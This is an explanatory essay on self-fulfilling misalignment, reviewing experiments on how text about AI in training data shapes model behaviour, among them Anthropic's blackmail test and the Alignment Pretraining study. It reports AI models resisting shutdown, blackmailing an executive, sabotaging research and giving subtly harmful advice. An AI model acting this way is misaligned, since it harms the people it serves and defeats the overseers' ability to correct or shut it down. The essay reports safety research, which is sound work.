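Language models are pretrained on text that includes plot summaries, fan fiction about HAL and long arguments over whether a real AI would behave like Skynet. From this text, a model learns how passages about AI tend to continue. Developers then train it to answer as an AI. If the AIs in its pretraining text mostly lie to their owners or fight to stay switched on, the model may predict that an AI in a similar scene will do the same, and as an assistant it would reply or act accordingly. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, after a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Alex Turner.

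A developer could reduce the influence of these stories by removing some from the pretraining text or adding different ones. Suppose the text contains 1,000 scenes in which an AI learns that its owners will switch it off, and in 700 of them it resists. A model that simply matched these proportions would continue a new scene of this kind with resistance 70 per cent of the time. Deleting half the scenes of resistance would lower that to 54 per cent (350 of 650). Keeping them all and adding 2,000 scenes in which the AI accepts being switched off would lower it to 23 per cent (700 of 3,000).

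Real models continue a scene based on what it resembles, not on a tally, so a prompt written like a thriller makes a thriller's ending more likely. Post-training changes the odds again. Without the 1,000 scenes, a model would still make a prediction, and might base it on how people in the rest of its training text behave when somebody threatens their lives.

### Changing only the text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by training language models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which makes it far smaller than the leading commercial models. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with nearly everything about AI filtered out. Others were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, about 1 per cent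 of the total, in which AIs behave badly or well when the stakes are high.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The bad option usually offers the AI something useful, such as power or survival. Tice and colleagues drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the added documents show AIs facing those situations. They drew the other 1,503 from a textbook and wrote no matching documents, to see whether the effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

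The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column covers the questions with matching documents.

| Text about AI in the training | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Bad examples added only in the last tenth of pretraining | 67 | 60 | 45 |
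| Bad examples added in a short extra stage at the end | 74 | 68 | 46 |
| Good examples added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 |

Choosing at random would produce the misaligned action half the time, so the ordinary model's 45 per cent seems to reflect the lack of a settled prediction about what an AI would do more than malice. Adding bad examples throughout training moved the rate only to about chance, and made no difference on the held-out questions. The late additions are better evidence for the theory, because they raised the rate to 67 and 74 per cent, well above chance, and the rise carried over to the held-out questions.

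Good examples had the largest effect. That effect also carried over to the other set of questions, so the model had not just memorised the right answers. However, the two sets share a format and cover many of the same dangers.

The filter that produced the second row deleted any document that named HAL 9000, Skynet or GLaDOS, the computer in the *Portal* games. It also deleted any that named OpenAI, mentioned large language models, or combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". This removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining text, and the similar filter for the later stage even removed a report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. The fall from 45 to 31 per cent is the effect of removing nearly all discussion of AI, and nobody can tell from this experiment how much of it is due to fiction.

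### Bad examples that did some good

All the models then had identical post-training, including examples of safe conduct. Afterwards, the model trained on bad examples from the start made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text (27 per cent compared with 35). It also did better on the held-out questions. This is evidence against the simple account that more stories about bad AIs always produce a worse AI.

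Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure makes the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. Earlier research found something similar with toxic language. A model that has seen enough of it may represent it more distinctly and so learn to avoid it more easily. But the models trained on the bad examples late behaved worse after post-training than the ordinary one, although they had seen only about a tenth as many. The team has no full explanation for these patterns. Science fiction on the web is spread throughout pretraining, as were the bad examples that did no lasting harm, but this is not enough to conclude that science fiction is harmless.

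By this point, the filtered model's advantage over the ordinary one had shrunk from 14 points to 4. The model trained with good examples kept much more of its advantage. When Tice and colleagues also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. A developer worried about science fiction would therefore do better to add good examples to the training data than to remove novels from it.

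The kind of text matters, though. In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues tried two sets of fiction as good examples. The first had more than 5,000 public-domain stories rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The second had some 29,000 new stories about a virtuous being with a made-up label in place of a name. Both sets did far worse than the documents about particular dilemmas. Tice and colleagues point out that most of the words in a story are about plot, scenery and other characters. They also think that models this small may be unable to apply a gentle example to a dangerous situation. The second set helped somewhat when they told the model that it was the being in the stories.

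Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the team could afford only one run of each version, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The tests had the models choose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world. The good examples also gave no lasting protection. When Tice and colleagues trained the models further on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all of them showed emergent misalignment, the broadly malicious behavior that GPT-4o acquired in the same way.

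### Why Claude blackmailed an executive

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, saw the problem in much larger models. In a test it published in 2025, an AI that handles a fictional company's email reads that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and that four models from other companies did so in 79 to 96 per cent.

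These rates come from tests in which the researchers gave each model a goal, a threat and the means to blackmail, so they do not describe ordinary use. Anthropic says it has not seen the behaviour outside tests. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", above all policymakers. A scene written to be vivid tends to resemble a thriller, and according to the theory, that resemblance should lead a model to produce a thriller's ending.

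Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude behave well was accidentally encouraging blackmail.
2. Training for other purposes, such as building its skills, had spilled over into its conduct.
3. The safety training had gaps, and where it gave no guidance, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

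They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of conversations, whereas in the blackmail test the model acts by itself with an email account. Conduct on the tests improved when they continued the safety training on experimental models, which should not have happened if that training was causing the misbehaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier Anthropic experiment, where standard training made a model safe on chat-like prompts but its misbehaviour persisted on agentic tasks, in which it had to act for itself.

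In another of the tests, an AI has a chance to sabotage cancer research. Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI various names, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the name was not Claude, although the rate was still quite high when it was. They infer that a different name detaches the model from the character that safety training built, so that it plays some other AI instead. The result is good evidence that the model's behavior depends partly on which AI it is supposed to be, but it doesn't show where the other AI's character came from.

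To change that character, the team had a model write stories about a superintelligent AI that lives by Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. The stories were plainly fictional, and none was meant to copy the blackmail scene. They totaled 14 million tokens, roughly a hundred novels' worth of text. A model that Kutasov and colleagues trained on the stories and then on ordinary conversations misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the conversations.

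A larger mixture worked better. When the team combined stories with documents about the constitution, such as imitation blog posts and podcast transcripts, the blackmail rate fell from 65 per cent to 19. That drop reflects the combined effect of the stories and the documents. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories narrate an AI's thoughts during an awkward conversation, as it sets a boundary or forgives itself for a mistake. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether this psychological detail is necessary, or whether any stories about a kind AI would be enough.

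Kutasov and colleagues got clear benefits from fiction, while Tice and colleagues got very little. Kutasov and colleagues used larger models, and their stories focused on the AI's reasons, whereas Tice and colleagues' stories gave Huckleberry Finn an AI companion. Either difference could explain the gap in results. Kutasov and colleagues warn that they developed their methods around Anthropic's training system, and that other developers may not get the same results.

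### What Anthropic measured and what it inferred

All of these experiments measured how a change in training altered behavior on tests. The influence of science fiction is an inference. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories", but they report no experiment that removed fiction from the pretraining text or traced the blackmail to particular documents.

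The success of the good stories does not prove that bad ones caused the misbehaviour. The model that Kutasov and colleagues used for comparison was trained on no extra stories, so stories about kind humans might have worked as well as stories about kind machines. Training without fiction also worked. The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Only 3 million tokens of this training cut the model's misbehaviour on three tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. Training on advice to users can evidently correct a fault that such advice did not cause, and the same may be true of stories.

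Training Claude on examples of an assistant that simply declined to misbehave had much less effect. About 10,000 such examples, in scenes very like the tests, lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. These results are at least as consistent with Claude having learned too little about acting well as with it having learned from too many fictional villains.

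Both accounts may be true. The models may have learned blackmail in pretraining, and the gap in safety training may have left it uncorrected. Later Claude models were presumably trained on much the same science fiction, yet Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scores zero on these tests, so the fiction alone was not enough to cause blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a version of the post for general readers, notes that models from many developers misbehaved in such tests. One would expect this if the models had all learned from the same web, but also if their developers had all concentrated on making chatbots polite.

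### The headlines

According to The Next Web's headline, Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail from stories about evil AI. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) attributes much the same claim to the company, and IFLScience reported that, according to Anthropic's results, science fiction writers were to blame. Anthropic's public statement, as reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026), was broader. The company believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...".

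Such text includes novels, news reports, forum posts and papers by researchers who worry about AI. Tice and colleagues took their questions from the writings of AI safety researchers, including some at Anthropic. Those writings contain more practical detail about how an AI might deceive its makers than *The Terminator* does. Neither team separated published science fiction from the rest. The headlines also leave out the gaps in safety training, for which Anthropic alone is responsible.

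Real chatbots are also a source of these stories. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) is a collection of 4,536 fairy tales written by twelve models. Some of the models received the leaked instructions that made Microsoft's Bing chatbot act as Sydney. Others had to reconstruct Sydney from their training text, which would include press coverage of its outbursts in 2023.

The Next Web also misdescribes the remedy as a set of stories in which cornered AIs choose differently. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenes resembling the tests, but the fictional stories in *Teaching Claude Why* were not about blackmail. The result is interesting because the model had to apply those stories to a situation they didn't describe.

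The economist Tyler Cowen, co-author of the blog Marginal Revolution, had already raised the possibility of self-fulfilling misalignment, and he takes Anthropic's statement as a reason for people to be more positive. If he means that writers should produce more cheerful stories about AI, the case is weak, because developers can generate as much hopeful text as they want themselves. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 for a billion tokens of model-written documents, many times the length of Anthropic's first set of stories.

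Despite the zero scores, Anthropic again found concerning behaviour when it later looked for it in a wide range of new simulated workplaces. *Alignment midtraining for animals* summarises a further worry raised by Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*. Text about superhuman AIs appears to be much darker than text about ordinary assistants, so the stories may influence models more once the models start to classify themselves as superhuman.

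### Stories without any robots

A model can also learn harmful behaviour from fiction that has nothing to do with AI. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 very short stories with only human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful character is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. In later conversations about ordinary matters such as cooking, money and home safety, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of those where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. Without the extra training, the figure for rude users was 0.3 per cent.

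Even a character's unspoken attitudes carried over to the model. In one set of stories, a character helps colleagues with spreadsheets competently and without complaint, but the narration describes the body language of someone who hates the work. After training on these stories, another model, Kimi-K2.6, chose a spreadsheet task over comforting somebody only 16 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent after training on stories with neutral narration.

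The characters who most resembled the assistant had the most influence. The researchers mixed stories about helpful people, who start talking about bees whenever somebody tells them not to do something, with stories about dismissive people, who talk about crows instead. They also swapped the two habits, in case one was easier to learn. The assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10 per cent. In preliminary tests, making the characters AIs instead of humans did not significantly strengthen the effect.

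This complicates the idea that a model just adopts a stock villain from its pretraining data, since changing the subject to bees is not typical of any stock character. It also makes filtering out robot stories look less promising. *Story Imprinting* cites a 2023 study in which Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated which pretraining documents had most influenced a model's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

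If resemblance also matters in published fiction, polite machines are the most worrying. HAL is courteous, knowledgeable and useful until its crew threaten it, and in that respect it is much more like a commercial assistant than Skynet is. This is a guess, because the stories in the experiments were artificial and repetitive, and in some tests the effect became much weaker when the researchers mixed them with other text, as happens in pretraining.

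A story of breakdown and recovery would give a model both kinds of example. In *2010*, HAL learns that helping the crew may destroy it, and helps them anyway. In many of the good documents that Tice and colleagues used, an AI similarly considers the wrong action and then rejects it. None of the experiments described here compared such stories with ones in which the AI is good throughout, or ones in which it goes wrong and stays wrong.

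### Rules of conduct from 824 works

Fiction can also supply instructions for an already trained model. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model list works in which an AI or robot makes an ethical decision. It listed 824, including 95 non-fiction books. The model then described each decision from memory, invented better and worse alternatives, and wrote rules that would have prevented the bad choices. This produced 9,056 questions and more than 13,000 rules. One question places the reader in the role of WALL-E just after it finds a green shoot in an old boot.

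Sermanet and colleagues had people judge which answers they would want a machine to give, and kept the answers on which the judges agreed. By this standard, the machines in the original works chose acceptably only 21.2 per cent of the time. A version of Google's Gemini chose acceptably 79.4 per cent of the time, and 95.8 per cent with a set of the rules in its instructions. Adding a prompt designed to make the model misbehave lowered its score to 23.3 per cent without the rules, but only to 92.3 per cent with them.

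So a model can learn hundreds of plots about bad machines and still rate most of the machines' decisions as wrong. That counts against the crudest version of self-fulfilling misalignment, in which learning a story is enough to make a model repeat it. It is weaker evidence about how a model will act, because Claude also behaved well in conversation before it blackmailed anyone as an agent. The human judgements cover only 264 answers to 51 questions. Fiction's low score also partly reflects the needs of a plot, since a computer that makes sensible decisions creates few problems for the characters to solve.

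Sermanet and colleagues never processed the works themselves, and the model's knowledge of them is imperfect. In its account, Skynet launches its missiles to preserve life on the planet, although in the films Skynet is protecting itself. Some of the rules also reflect the attitudes of their sources. A raw rule drawn from *R.U.R.* forbids a robot to start violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense", an exception Skynet could have claimed. During the assembly of one set of 128 rules, an automatic check rejected 579 candidates for ethical problems, and the researchers use a further process to amend the rules that remain.
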